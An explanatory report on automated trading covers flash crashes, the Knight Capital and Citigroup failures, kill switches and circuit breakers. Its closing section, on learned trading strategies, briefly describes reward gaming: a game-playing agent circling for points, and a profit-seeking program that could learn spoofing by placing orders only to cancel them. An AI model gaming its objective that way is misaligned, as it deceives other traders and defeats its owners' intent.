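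A larger and less thoroughly studied crash hit crypto markets on October 10, 2025, after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China. Many crypto traders use leverage, which means they control a position much larger than the money they put down. Someone with $10,000 of collateral and a $100,000 bet on bitcoin loses the whole $10,000 if the price falls by 10 percent. To avoid being left with a debt it can't collect, the exchange's software automatically sells the position before that point. The sale lowers the price further, which can force the exchange to close the positions of traders who had borrowed less. The data company CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of these forced closures within 24 hours.

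The collateral can also lose value. *The Weekend Crypto Crash*, an investment firm's commentary, describes how the exchanges kept using prices from moments when there were almost no buyers. ATOM, a token that had been trading for several dollars, briefly sold for one cent. Few people would have valued it that low, but the software used such prices to identify traders who had run out of collateral, then sold their holdings.

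The traders had chosen their bets and leverage, and the exchanges had written the closure rules in advance, so no person had to decide on any of the sales in the cascade. In 2010 the fund company could have cancelled its order, whereas a crypto trader facing closure could at best add collateral in time to prevent it. The figures for the crypto crash come from a data company and a market commentary rather than from records of every account, so nobody can yet divide the fall between the tariff news and the forced selling with the precision Kirilenko and colleagues achieved for the E-mini.

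### Counting the small crashes

These episodes are famous because they were large. If flash crashes are a normal product of automated markets, smaller ones should be common, and several researchers have tried to count them.

Neil Johnson and colleagues, in *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology Beyond Human Response Time* (2013), searched US share prices from January 2006 to February 2011. They counted a crash when a share's price ticked down at least ten times in a row and fell by more than 0.8 percent, all within 1.5 seconds. An equally fast rise counted as a spike. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, about 14 per trading day across the market.

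Johnson and colleagues compared the length of these events with how quickly people react. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to notice that the king is in check, and many of the events ended sooner. The number and pattern of events also changed at around that duration. They took this as a sign that in shorter events machines were trading only with other machines, and they built a model in which many programs crowd into the same few strategies.

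Golub, Keane and Poon offered a plainer explanation in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012). They applied a similar definition to four especially volatile months and examined the orders behind each event. About two thirds began with an intermarket sweep order, which an exchange executes immediately without checking for better prices on other exchanges, because the sender is supposed to have done so already. US rules protect only the best price on each exchange, so a large sell order of this type can trade with one exchange's buyers at worse and worse prices while better prices are available elsewhere.

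A price that falls ten times in under a second could be the result of several programs reacting to each other, as in the flash-war argument, or of one trader sending one oversized order. The price record looks much the same in both cases. The count of 18,520 is based on prices alone, so it can show that nobody had time to intervene, but showing that algorithms set each other off would require examining the orders.

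The total also depends heavily on the definition. The St. Louis Fed's *What Causes "Jumps" in Stock Prices?* (2025) used millisecond data on one fund that follows the Dow Jones index and found 638 jumps between 2007 and early 2020, or about four a month. Bouchaud's *Why do prices jump?* uses a looser standard, counting any one-minute move more than four times the usual size. By that standard, an individual share jumps every few days, about 20 times as often as it would if price changes followed a bell curve. After years of research, Bouchaud still regards the cause as unsettled.

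Price jumps are frequent but still hard to predict. After studying a past crash, Menkveld suggested in 2017 that widening price gaps between exchanges could serve as an alarm. Menkveld, Saru and Yu (2025), in *Price dislocations*, later examined sudden large moves in European share-index futures, using the public order book and confidential records of who was trading. The order book accounted for most of the moves as they happened, but predicting them proved extremely hard. More traders took part on both sides during the moves, which Menkveld and colleagues read as a sign of resilience. A supervisor who waits for a clear warning before stepping in may therefore not get one, even with better data than any single trading firm has.

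## What happens when one firm's own limits fail?

A trading firm controls its own programs but not how rival programs react to a shock. It approves the software, sets the limits and has a record of every order it sends. A failure inside one firm is therefore a fairer test than a flash crash of whether people can keep control of risk while machines trade.

### A limit that nobody had connected

Knight Capital, a US broker, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. Its order router, SMARS, received parent orders and sent child orders to the exchanges. On August 1, 2012, SMARS turned 212 parent orders from small investors into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the SEC order that settled the case, describes what went wrong. Knight accepted the settlement without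 admitting or denying the findings.

The trouble began with Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the router and did not test Power Peg again. After that, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if anyone switched it on.

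In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme due to start on August 1. The new code reused the on-off setting that had once activated Power Peg. This was safe only if the new code replaced the old on all eight of the router's servers, but a technician copied it to only seven. Knight did not require a second person to check the installation. When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg.

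Knight's staff could have found the fault in time. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 emails that referred to SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff did not generally read them, and nobody acted on them. The firm had almost an hour and a half to react before the market opened at 9:30 and the program made its first unwanted trade, so the speed of the machines does not explain this part of the failure.

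Knight also had some limits. It capped the price of orders relative to the market, but the cap did not cover orders that arrived before the opening, as these 212 had. It had also set a $2 million limit on the 33 Account, which held trades its systems could not match to an unfilled order. But nobody had connected that limit to the software that sent orders. By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short another $3.15 billion. At the average rate over the 45 minutes, these positions would have passed $2 million in about a second.

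The most important missing control was therefore a limit on the whole firm's exposure that would automatically stop new orders. SMARS had no control of this kind, although Knight evidently knew how to build one, because one of its trading groups had some strategies that shut down when their losses passed a set level.

Senior staff noticed large positions building up in the 33 Account as soon as the market opened, but they could not tell where the positions were coming from because the account mixed trades from several sources. The main monitoring screen raised no alarms and did not display the limits, so staff had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it did not send that information to SMARS. Knight also had no check comparing the orders entering the router with those leaving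 it, which would have exposed the fault, since 212 orders were going in and millions were coming out.

The technology staff looked for the cause while the system was still trading. They tried a repair before they understood the fault, removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Power Peg was still on those servers too, so further orders activated it there and the fault spread. The staff were on the loop for 45 minutes, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

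Knight lost more than $460 million and, as Min and Borch recount, a competitor soon bought the firm. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls of this kind.

An earlier accident had given Knight a reason to look for the gap. In October 2011, one of its desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise, sent out live price quotes based on it, and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not check whether its other systems could send bad orders. Its compliance review could not reveal missing controls either, because staff mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked.

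### Warnings that a trader could click through

Citigroup's London trading business had many more automatic checks than Knight. On May 2, 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader there wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. Traders could enter the size of a sale in the order system either in dollars or in units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created a basket of orders to sell $444 billion of shares.

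The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) shows that the trader did check the total, using a field that multiplied the number of units by the index price. But the price feed was down, so the software used a price of minus one. The field showed minus 58 million, which looked like the intended sale. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

The FCA's figures make it possible to follow the basket through the firm's controls.

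| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| The execution algorithm received the rest | 284 | $189 billion |
| Other controls suspended orders during the sale | 242 | $163 billion |
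| Orders could still trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| The algorithm had sold shares by then | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

Early on, two hard blocks removed over half of the basket by value. One cancelled any order for more than $2 billion of a single stock, and the other cancelled any order for more than 200 million shares.

But both limits applied to each share separately, so a basket of 349 orders, each just under $2 billion, could have totalled almost $700 billion without triggering the value block. London had no hard block on a basket's total value. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013, and by 2022 that block cancelled any basket worth more than $4 billion. The FCA concluded that the same block in London would have prevented the incident.

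The soft warnings did not stop the sale. At 8:56 a window opened with a list of 711 messages, 18 of them visible at a time. Sixty-five concerned hard blocks and 646 were soft warnings, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) in the parallel case brought by the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisor of banks and large investment firms. The trader could cancel the basket or override all the soft warnings with one click, and overrode them without scrolling down.

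The most useful message would have been the one about the basket's total value, which had a soft limit of $100 million. It was at the bottom of the list. Because of the missing price data, it stated only that the total could not be found.

A final window then showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, or roughly 3,400 times the intended sale. The trader clicked "OK". The trader was in the loop and had the correct figure on the screen, but approved 291 orders at once, whereas an operator of the C-RAM system that Scharre describes confirms one target at a time.

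Earlier problems at Citigroup help explain why the warnings had so little effect. In November 2020 another trade on the same desk went wrong after a trader closed an accurate warning. The trader said that the warning window came up frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. People learn to dismiss a warning that appears often and rarely matters. Internal reviews that year also found that managers did not monitor how traders overrode soft limits.

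The FCA also blamed the design of the window, since a good warning should make a trader pause and review the order. Citigroup's window did the opposite, because a worse mistake produced a longer list, which made anyone less likely to read it. Lo (2017) argues more generally in *Moore's Law vs. Murphy's Law in the Financial System* that finance needs technology "capable of adapting to the foibles in human behavior".

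Firms can't turn every soft warning into a hard block, because size alone does not distinguish a typing error from a large sale that a client wants. Citigroup's soft limit for a single share was $50 million and its hard limit was $2 billion, 40 times as much. The order system relied on the trader's attention for orders between those two limits.

Within days of the incident, Citigroup cut the hard limit to $250 million, and it soon added a block in London on whole baskets above $4 billion. A mistaken basket of $1.4 billion, the amount Citigroup sold, would still pass that block, although the tighter limits on single shares might catch parts of it.

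The instruction given to the algorithm reduced the damage. Unlike the fund company's program in the 2010 flash crash, Citigroup's algorithm had to spread the sale over the rest of the day, so after 14 minutes it had sold less than 1 percent of the $189 billion it received. Even so, an index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4 percent within five minutes of the start of the sale.

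### Why the monitors were slower than the trader

Citigroup had two teams that should have noticed the sale as it happened. The desk that normally watched the firm's own algorithmic orders was on scheduled leave. At 8:48, eight minutes before the warning window opened, it had handed over to a desk that usually watched client orders. The covering desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and did not pass them on. While the market fell, its staff answered clients' questions about the fall, phoned other trading desks and read the news to find the cause.

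The other team monitored trading across the firm for signs of disorderly markets. Its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, so the incident looked far smaller than it was. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the sale. When nobody replied, the team waited four hours to follow up.

The trader found the mistake partly by luck. At 9:07 the trader opened a risk screen to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade, expecting to see a positive position of about $1.1 billion. The screen showed a negative position of $800 million that was growing quickly. The trader went back to the order system, found the error, and after several attempts cancelled the orders at 9:10:30.

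Meanwhile, the controls inside the algorithm had automatically suspended most of the orders. One control, which stopped trading in a share if its price had moved too far since the order arrived, would have suspended more if Citigroup had kept it up to date. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, the responsible desk raised the control's threshold from 5 percent to 15 percent. The change was reasonable at the time, but nobody reviewed it for the next two years. On the day of the incident, the control suspended only eight orders.

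Citigroup lost $48 million, around a tenth of Knight's loss, though its mistaken order was far larger. The two regulators fined it about £62 million in total. Hard blocks, automatic suspensions and a slow selling schedule explain much of the difference between the two losses. The staff assigned to monitor the sale did not contribute to it. As in the sterling crash of 2016, the people on duty were not the best suited to watching the programs.

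### Limits open to the people they should bind

Two Sigma, a US investment manager, trades for its clients using algorithms that make investment decisions based on models of how securities will perform. Its staff therefore mainly build the models and control changes to them. In *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), the SEC accuses a former Two Sigma employee, Jian Wu, of secretly altering at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023.

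Wu allegedly told the firm that the models produced unique forecasts, when the changes had made them close copies of other Two Sigma models. A firm may buy more of a share when it believes that two models have independently predicted a rise. If one model is a copy of the other, the firm has counted the same forecast twice and may buy too much.

The SEC alleges that the changes led Two Sigma to trade in amounts, concentrations and frequencies it had not intended. Some clients lost at least $165 million, which the firm repaid, while Wu received millions of dollars in extra pay. Prosecutors brought criminal charges on the same day as the SEC's civil case. *Parallel SEC Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025), from the law firm Foley & Lardner, reports that they described Wu as a fugitive. No court had yet tested the allegations.

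The SEC had already issued an order against Two Sigma itself in January 2025, in which it found that staff had known for years that the models were vulnerable to unauthorised changes before the firm fixed the problem. That finding matters more for the division of labour than Wu's motives do, because Two Sigma relied on people to decide how its models should trade but let an employee change that decision without anyone else's agreement.

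The alleged changes went on for 21 months, so faster monitoring of individual orders would probably not have helped. Pre-trade limits are designed to catch orders that look wrong, but an order of ordinary size and price can still carry out a strategy that nobody at the firm approved. Someone other than the strategy's developer has to compare the model in use with the one the firm approved to catch an unauthorized change.

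Traders can loosen their own limits without being dishonest. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that Citigroup's equity derivatives traders changed the maximum trade size in an automatic quoting system about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021, including 31 increases. A risk committee should have approved these changes, but the traders did not know they needed permission. Blocking an order offers little protection if the trader can raise the threshold and try again.

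This makes the contrast between hard and soft limits less sharp than it first appears. Firms sometimes have good reasons to change a hard limit, so somebody must have the power to do it. The protection depends on that person being independent of the trader and on someone checking later whether the new limit still makes sense. Stricter rules about who could change its limits would not have saved Knight, because its $2 million limit was never connected to its orders. Two Sigma would have gained little from a hard block on order size. The two firms needed different repairs, and a general promise that humans control the risk limits would have hidden that difference.

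### The failures that nobody publishes

When a hard block catches a typing error, the trader corrects the figure and carries on, and regulators rarely have a reason to publish anything about it. Published cases of failure are also scarce. The barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024), one of whose members advised the Prudential Regulation Authority, describes the Citigroup fine as that regulator's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. Such cases are good evidence of how limits fail, but they can't show how often this happens.

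The missing cases could bias the picture in either direction, because leaving out errors that limits stopped makes the limits look worse than they are, while leaving out small losses and failures that firms never discovered makes them look better. Lo suggests that the real surprise may be how few technological accidents finance has had, and attributes this partly to investors who profit from other people's errors and so help to correct prices. That may protect the market, but it does little to help the firm that made the error.

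Citigroup nearly repeated the Knight failure in May 2021, and the incident is on record only because the firm later made a larger mistake. A client sent Citigroup an order to carry out by algorithm, and the firm's software began generating about 600 child orders a second. The exchange noticed the problem at 2:27 p.m. Citigroup's staff cancelled the parent order at 2:45, after the software had produced more than a million child orders.

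Four months earlier, the business had asked its technology team to switch off some checks that another system already performed. Because of a software bug, this also switched off the control that detected duplicate orders. The staff monitoring the algorithm received no alert, because the alert came from that control. The Prudential Regulation Authority describes the incident in its notice about the $444 billion basket and gives no figure for any loss.

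Successful interventions are even harder to study. Min and Borch learned of one because Tyler Capital, a London firm whose programs learn their own trading strategies, gave them rare access to its staff and internal documents. In February 2017 a ship's anchor cut both undersea cables the firm used to monitor its trading in Chicago. The program ran on a computer beside the exchange and kept trading normally. Staff still had a slower way to watch it, but the head of trading decided this was not good enough and used the kill switch.

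The firm had lost no money and broken no rule, so a regulator would have had little reason to write about it. The firm finished responding about 30 minutes after the first alert. By comparison, Knight's router made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

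## Do kill switches and trading halts work?

Tyler Capital's staff could take half an hour to use their kill switch because the program they were stopping was working properly. A faulty program can do too much damage in that time, so markets combine kill switches with other layers of safeguards, from checks on individual orders to a nationwide halt in share trading.

| Safeguard | Who or what triggers it | How fast it acts | What it stops |
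|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | Software at the firm or its broker | Before the order leaves | One order |
| Kill switch | The firm's staff, or software they have set up | Almost at once, after a decision that can take many minutes | One firm's orders |
| Cut-off by a broker or exchange | The broker's or exchange's staff or software | At once if automatic, minutes if people have to confer | One firm's or client's access |
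| Halt in one share or fund | The exchange's software | In the US, after 15 seconds at a price limit | Everyone's trading in it, usually for five minutes |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | The exchanges' software | In the US, once the S&P 500 is 7 percent below the previous day's close | All share trading, for 15 minutes |

Only the pre-trade limit acts before an order can do harm. The other controls respond to trading that has already gone wrong, and those that need a person to decide are the slowest.

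An exchange can suspend a firm that is sending it bad orders, but it may call the firm first. European rules require trading firms to ensure that the exchange can always reach the staff who monitor their algorithms. Bad orders can keep arriving while the exchange and the firm confer. In Citigroup's duplicate-order incident of May 2021, about 650,000 more child orders went out in the 18 minutes between the exchange noticing the problem and Citigroup's staff cancelling the parent order.

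### What the law requires

Many trading firms reach the exchange through a broker, and in the United States the broker must check their orders. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) set out the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5). Brokers must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, as well as orders that look like mistakes. They must also restrict their trading systems to authorised people and ensure that surveillance staff receive immediate reports of completed trades. With limited exceptions, the SEC requires these controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a client cannot loosen them to trade faster.

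The rule describes what the controls must achieve and does not specifically require a kill switch. It was already in force when Knight failed, so the legal duty to have limits did not ensure that Knight had connected them to its orders.

The European Commission's regulation on algorithmic trading, which the industry calls RTS 6 (for "regulatory technical standard"), requires a kill switch. A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its waiting orders on any or all exchanges. It must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that it can stop one source of trouble without stopping everything. Compliance staff, who check that the firm obeys the rules, must always have access to the kill switch or be able to reach someone who does.

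Cancelling orders does not undo trades. If Knight had used a kill switch after ten minutes, it would still have owned the shares it had bought by then. Stopping can even increase a firm's risk. If a program buys futures in Chicago and a kill switch stops it before it sells the matching shares in New York, the firm holds the futures with nothing to offset them.

RTS 6 therefore also requires a firm to have a plan for managing the orders and positions that remain, and to be able to shut down its algorithms without creating disorderly trading conditions. No firm can fully guarantee an orderly shutdown, because the effect when it leaves the market depends partly on how many other firms leave at the same time.

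The regulation requires alerts within five seconds, but a person still has to understand the alert and decide what to do. It also requires a firm to count how many times an algorithm has applied its strategy and to disable the system automatically after a set number of repetitions, without waiting for a person to decide. The system then stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This suits a fault like Power Peg, which repeated the same action indefinitely, because trading stays paused if people are slow to respond.

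ESMA's briefing of February 2026 describes in more detail what supervisors should expect, though it is not binding and does not change RTS 6. Traders should not be able to get round a hard block, for instance by slicing a blocked order into smaller ones. Overriding a soft warning should take some effort, such as retyping the order's details. Retyping them might have made Citigroup's trader look harder at the $444 billion basket than a single click did. Firms should also apply limits to the parent order and to the running total of its child orders, which would catch a program that keeps sending child orders after the parent order is complete.

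### What the regulator found, and what nobody publishes

In August 2025 the FCA reported on how well ten trading firms of various sizes complied with RTS 6. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran these checks on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. The firms released new algorithms in stages, starting with small pilot trades that staff examined closely. Their self-assessments had improved since the FCA's previous review in 2018.

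The weaknesses were mostly in the work people do around the controls. At some firms, nobody had clearly defined or documented who was responsible for each limit. Some compliance staff did not understand the limits well enough to challenge the traders. Some firms tested their algorithms against too narrow a range of market conditions, and some that used other companies' algorithms poorly understood how those algorithms had been developed.

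Unclear ownership of a limit matters because limits go out of date, as happened with the price threshold that Citigroup raised during the pandemic. A review that checked only whether the control existed would have missed the problem.

The FCA based its findings on the firms' self-assessments and supporting documents, followed by data requests and meetings. It does not report triggering the controls itself to test them. The review is therefore fairly good evidence that firms have the required safeguards, but weaker evidence of how they would perform in a crisis.

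Nobody outside the industry seems to know how often firms use kill switches. The FCA reported nothing about them. Min and Borch call it routine for a firm to use one when its losses become excessive, but give no count. ESMA expects firms to record, for their own reviews, how often their pre-trade limits stop or flag an order, but this expectation does not extend to kill switches.

Even small details about supervision can be hard to obtain. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, disclosed that after the review the regulator had asked two firms for attestations, or formal assurances, that they would make progress in meeting the rules.

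To judge how well kill switches work, an outsider would need to know how many times firms had used them, how long after the fault began, how much each firm had lost by then, and how often the alarm was false. Without those figures, an outsider cannot tell whether a firm that has never used its kill switch has excellent limits or staff who are reluctant to stop a profitable program.

### When every firm stops at once

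Even a kill switch that works perfectly for a firm can cause trouble for the market. Min and Borch reached this conclusion after research that included 189 interviews at 141 institutions between 2017 and 2020 and three visits to Tyler Capital. They started from the debate over whether organisations can prevent accidents in complicated technology.

Perrow's theory of normal accidents gives reason to be pessimistic about kill switches and trading halts. It attributes such accidents to complex interaction, where parts of a system affect each other in ways nobody planned or can understand in time, and tight coupling, where a change in one part passes quickly to the next, with little slack for anyone to intervene. Safety devices can make matters worse by adding parts and encouraging overconfidence.

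Automated markets have both properties. The United States had 13 stock exchanges and more than 40 other trading venues when Min and Borch wrote. Algorithms from competing firms monitor the same lists of waiting orders and respond to each other's changes, and arbitrage carries a price movement from Chicago to New York in milliseconds. Each program may follow simple instructions, but their combined behavior can be unpredictable.

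Other researchers are more optimistic because they have studied organisations that do dangerous work for years with few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Staff in these "high-reliability organisations" look for and report small failures. In an emergency, they let the people who know most about the problem decide, whatever their rank.

Min and Borch found these habits at Tyler Capital. After the anchor cut the firm's cables, the head of trading, rather than the machine-learning experts, led the response. The network came back about 12 hours later. The staff then checked every order, kept a backup network running for another 12 hours and met to work out what they could have done better.

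In 2018 Tyler also paid a US law firm to run a simulated disaster. In the scenario, several failures made Tyler's trading strategies interact badly and build up large positions, which set off a market panic while the firm's normal monitoring was not working. Staff had to loosen some of Tyler's real controls to make the scenario possible, and then had to answer the kind of questions a regulator would ask. The lawyers concluded that the protections were extremely strong, but they were not fully independent because Tyler was paying them. Min and Borch checked what staff told them against documents and their own observations, and believe that the firm's commitment was genuine and that it had probably gone further than most of its competitors.

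When one medium-sized firm leaves a market, others can usually take its place. Problems arise when many leave for the same reason, as they did during the 2010 flash crash. High-frequency firms buy price data directly from each exchange and compare it with a slower public feed that combines data from all the exchanges. If the two differ, the firm may be trading on false prices, so its software often stops. On the afternoon of the crash, the New York Stock Exchange's direct feeds were on average only 0.008 seconds late, but the data it sent to the public feed was more than 20 seconds late for some shares. Many firms' programs detected the mismatch and stopped trading, which removed buyers from a market already short of them.

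Each of these firms did what a careful supervisor would want, but when many firms pause at once, they can make a fall in price worse. Suppose ten firms are each ready to buy 100 contracts near the current price, and an investor wants to sell 600. If one firm pauses, the other nine can still buy 900. If five pause because they all run the same check on their data, the other five can buy only 500, and the seller has to accept a much lower price for the rest. That lower price may then trigger the loss limits of the firms that kept trading.

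It is uncertain how much these data checks contributed to the 2010 crash. The regulators' staff concluded that the checks did not play a dominant role, but Min and Borch cite researchers who disagree. The price fall also triggered internal risk limits that led firms to cut back or stop trading, so the paradox does not depend entirely on the delayed data.

One possible remedy is to require some firms to keep trading. Exchanges give designated market makers certain benefits in return for agreeing to offer to buy and sell. But Min and Borch found that the London Stock Exchange's standard agreement required market makers in derivatives to be present for only half of a normal trading day. CME Amsterdam had the same requirement and waived it in periods of extreme volatility, when other traders may need the market makers most. A stricter duty would help only up to a point, because a firm that has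 lost track of its own orders should be able to stop.

### What went wrong on August 24, 2015

A halt that applies to everyone avoids part of this problem, because sellers stop along with buyers and no firm loses business to a rival by pausing. After the 2010 crash, US exchanges introduced halts for individual stocks and funds. Each has a price band based on its recent trading. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock or fund pauses on every exchange for five minutes.

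US exchanges halted trading in this way 1,278 times on August 24, 2015, after worries about China's economy had pushed down share prices around the world. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of the halts were in 327 exchange-traded products, most of them funds like SPY. These products averaged more than three halts each, so one pause was often not enough to restore normal trading. About 80 percent of exchange-traded products had no halts.

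Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces the SEC staff's summary of their study of August 24, 2015. Before the stock market opened that day, the E-mini had fallen by its limit of 5 percent, and trading in it paused from 9:25 to 9:30. In the minutes after 9:30, trading volume in the largest companies was more than five times its usual level, while the number of shares on offer near the current price was more than 70 percent lower than usual. For exchange-traded products, that number was more than 90 percent lower. Gerig and Murphy's *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* also attributes the halts in these funds to a surge in trading combined with a withdrawal of liquidity.

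The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) made the problem worse by opening late. Part of its opening process was manual, especially on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38 percent of its companies in the S&P 500. A fund's price depends on the prices of the shares it owns, so arbitrage firms could not reliably tell whether a fund was cheap. But the delay cannot explain everything. InvestmentNews notes that a fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 also swung sharply, although every Nasdaq share had opened on time.

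The late opening also affected the market-wide circuit breaker, which depends on the official level of the S&P 500 index. The index provider generally used prices only from the exchange where each company had its main listing, so it used Friday's closing prices for stocks that had not yet opened on the NYSE. The official index fell by at most 5.2 percent. The shares that SPY owned fell in value by 8 percent, based on the latest trades on all exchanges, which was more than the 7 percent needed to trigger a halt.

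The circuit breaker did not trigger because it was using old prices, much as Citigroup's screen showed the wrong total because its price feed was down. This may have been lucky, since SPY reached its lowest price at 9:35 and was back above its opening price by 9:40. A 15-minute halt that started near the low would have kept the market closed until about 9:50. But a halt might also have spared the people who sold at the bottom.

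The halts in single shares were also uneven. Shares in six of the 41 largest companies fell more than 20 percent below their previous close soon after opening, but trading was paused in only one of the six.

Some of these faults could be repaired. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* describes how price collars slowed the return to trading. These collars limited the price at which a halted security could reopen. If no one will buy at a price within the collar, the reopening auction cannot match buyers with sellers. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* set out repairs including wider collars and the automatic extension of a halt when a security was not ready to reopen.

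### China and the rush to sell

China's market-wide circuit breaker took effect on January 4, 2016, and lasted four trading days. A 5 percent fall in an index of large companies would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall would close the market for the rest of the day. Both halts occurred on the first day and again on January 7, when the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The authorities suspended the rule that night.

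*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed the adjustment of prices to new information, and contributed to volatility and speculation. The two triggers were only two percentage points apart. After the first halt, investors knew that a small further fall would stop trading until the next day, so anyone who might need to sell had a strong reason to do it immediately. In the United States, the first two triggers are six points apart, at falls of 7 and 13 percent.

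Economists call this pull towards the trigger the magnet effect. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues studied it in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), using a model in which investors trade to share risk. An investor who has borrowed money to buy shares normally relies on being able to sell some of them if the price falls. A halt would prevent that, so the investor has a reason to sell before it starts. According to MIT Sloan, where Chen teaches, the model compares the same market with and without a circuit breaker to isolate the breaker's effect. In the model, the breaker generally lowers share prices, and prices become much more volatile and trading surges as the market approaches the trigger.

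Greater volatility makes the halt itself more likely, and a simpler calculation than theirs shows why. Suppose price changes are random and have no trend. The chance that the index will touch the trigger before the end of the day is then

2 × Φ(−d/s)

where d is the distance to the trigger, s is the standard deviation of the price change over the rest of the day, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the index is 2 percent above the trigger and s is 2 percent, the chance is about 32 percent. If nervous selling raises s to 3 percent, the chance rises to about 50 percent, even though nothing has changed at the companies in the index.

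This is difficult to test on real markets, because a market that has already fallen 6 percent is likely to be volatile with or without a circuit breaker, and nobody can rerun the day without one. Chen and colleagues report empirical support for the model's predictions. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) offers more specific evidence from a small group of shares that rose to their daily price ceiling while the wider market collapsed. By one measure, the pull towards the ceiling became six times as strong when the index came within 3 percent of its circuit breaker. That pattern is harder to explain as ordinary panic, because these investors were rushing to buy.

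### When a pause helps

The magnet effect is mainly an argument against halts that traders can see coming, because those are the only ones they can rush to beat. In China, everyone could see how far the index was from the 5 percent threshold. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds, in another theoretical model, that a halt triggered by volatility does less harm than one triggered by a fixed price.

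The five-second pause in E-mini trading in 2010 was less predictable, because other traders could not see the stop orders that triggered it. The price steadied afterwards, which is the best-known evidence that a halt can work, though one recovery cannot prove that the pause caused it. Min and Borch point out that the NYSE had slowed trading in some shares earlier that afternoon without calming the market. Unlike the E-mini, which traded only in Chicago, those shares could still trade on other exchanges. The later US rule prevents this by pausing a share everywhere at once.

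A pause is most likely to help when a price has fallen because buyers are temporarily missing. It gives people seconds or minutes to check whether their data is right, and a reopening auction gathers the available orders in one place. The conditions that Gerig and Murphy describe in August 2015 fit this pattern, although the repeated halts that morning suggest that buyers needed more time or a better auction. In the model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, a circuit breaker can make investors as a whole better or worse off.

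The case for halts is weaker when investors are selling because of lasting bad news. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the US market-wide circuit breaker halted trading on four days. Chen asked whether the market needed to stop so often during such a fundamental shock. Each halt lasted fifteen minutes, which was long enough to check a price feed or read a government announcement, but investors who expected months of lost business still had the same reason to sell when trading resumed.

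## How much of the strategy is still human?

Since 2014, a machine-learning system, rather than traders, has devised the trading strategies at Tyler Capital, the London firm that stopped its program after an anchor cut its cables. Staff watch the program, limit what it can do and decide when to stop it, but they don't write the rules it trades by. They may often not know why it made its trades, but a kill switch works the same way whether or not they do.

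Developers who wrote strategies by hand had already stopped choosing individual trades, but they still chose which opportunities to pursue. At a firm like Tyler, people instead choose what the system learns from and what counts as success, so people have handed a level of decisions to machines at least twice.

### What people know about a learned strategy

Borch, one of the two researchers who studied Tyler, compared hand-written and learned strategies in a separate study based on 213 interviews with people involved in automated trading. It covers "knowledge risk", which is the harm that comes from relying on particular knowledge or lacking it, and principal-agent problems, which arise when someone delegates a decision to an agent with different goals or better information.

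A developer who writes a rule to exploit the lag between bond prices in New York and Chicago can explain why it makes money, and therefore knows when to worry, for instance when rivals install faster lines. A learning system might find the same pattern in its data and combine it with hundreds of others. The results could be just as good, but nobody would know which change in the market would make them worse.

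Borch found that some forms of machine learning leave people unable to understand how and why the system produces its trading rules. They also change the knowledge risks, particularly when market conditions change dramatically. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a study by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, notes that markets under stress behave differently from the historical data that firms use to train and check their models.

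Delegating to a program also differs from delegating to an employee. A manager can question a trader, change the trader's pay or report the trader to the police. A learning program has no career to protect, but it can pursue its goal in ways its owners never wanted. The AFM gives the example of a program trained to win a boat-racing game, which ignored the finish line and drove in circles to collect bonus points.

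The trading equivalent could be illegal. A program rewarded only for profit could discover by trial and error that large buy orders raise the price at which it can sell. With no understanding that this deceives people, it might then place orders only to cancel them, as the London trader Navinder Sarao did with E-minis. The AFM adds that building a rule against this behaviour into the program's goal may not fully prevent it, and that later training can weaken the rule.

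### What firms let AI do in 2026

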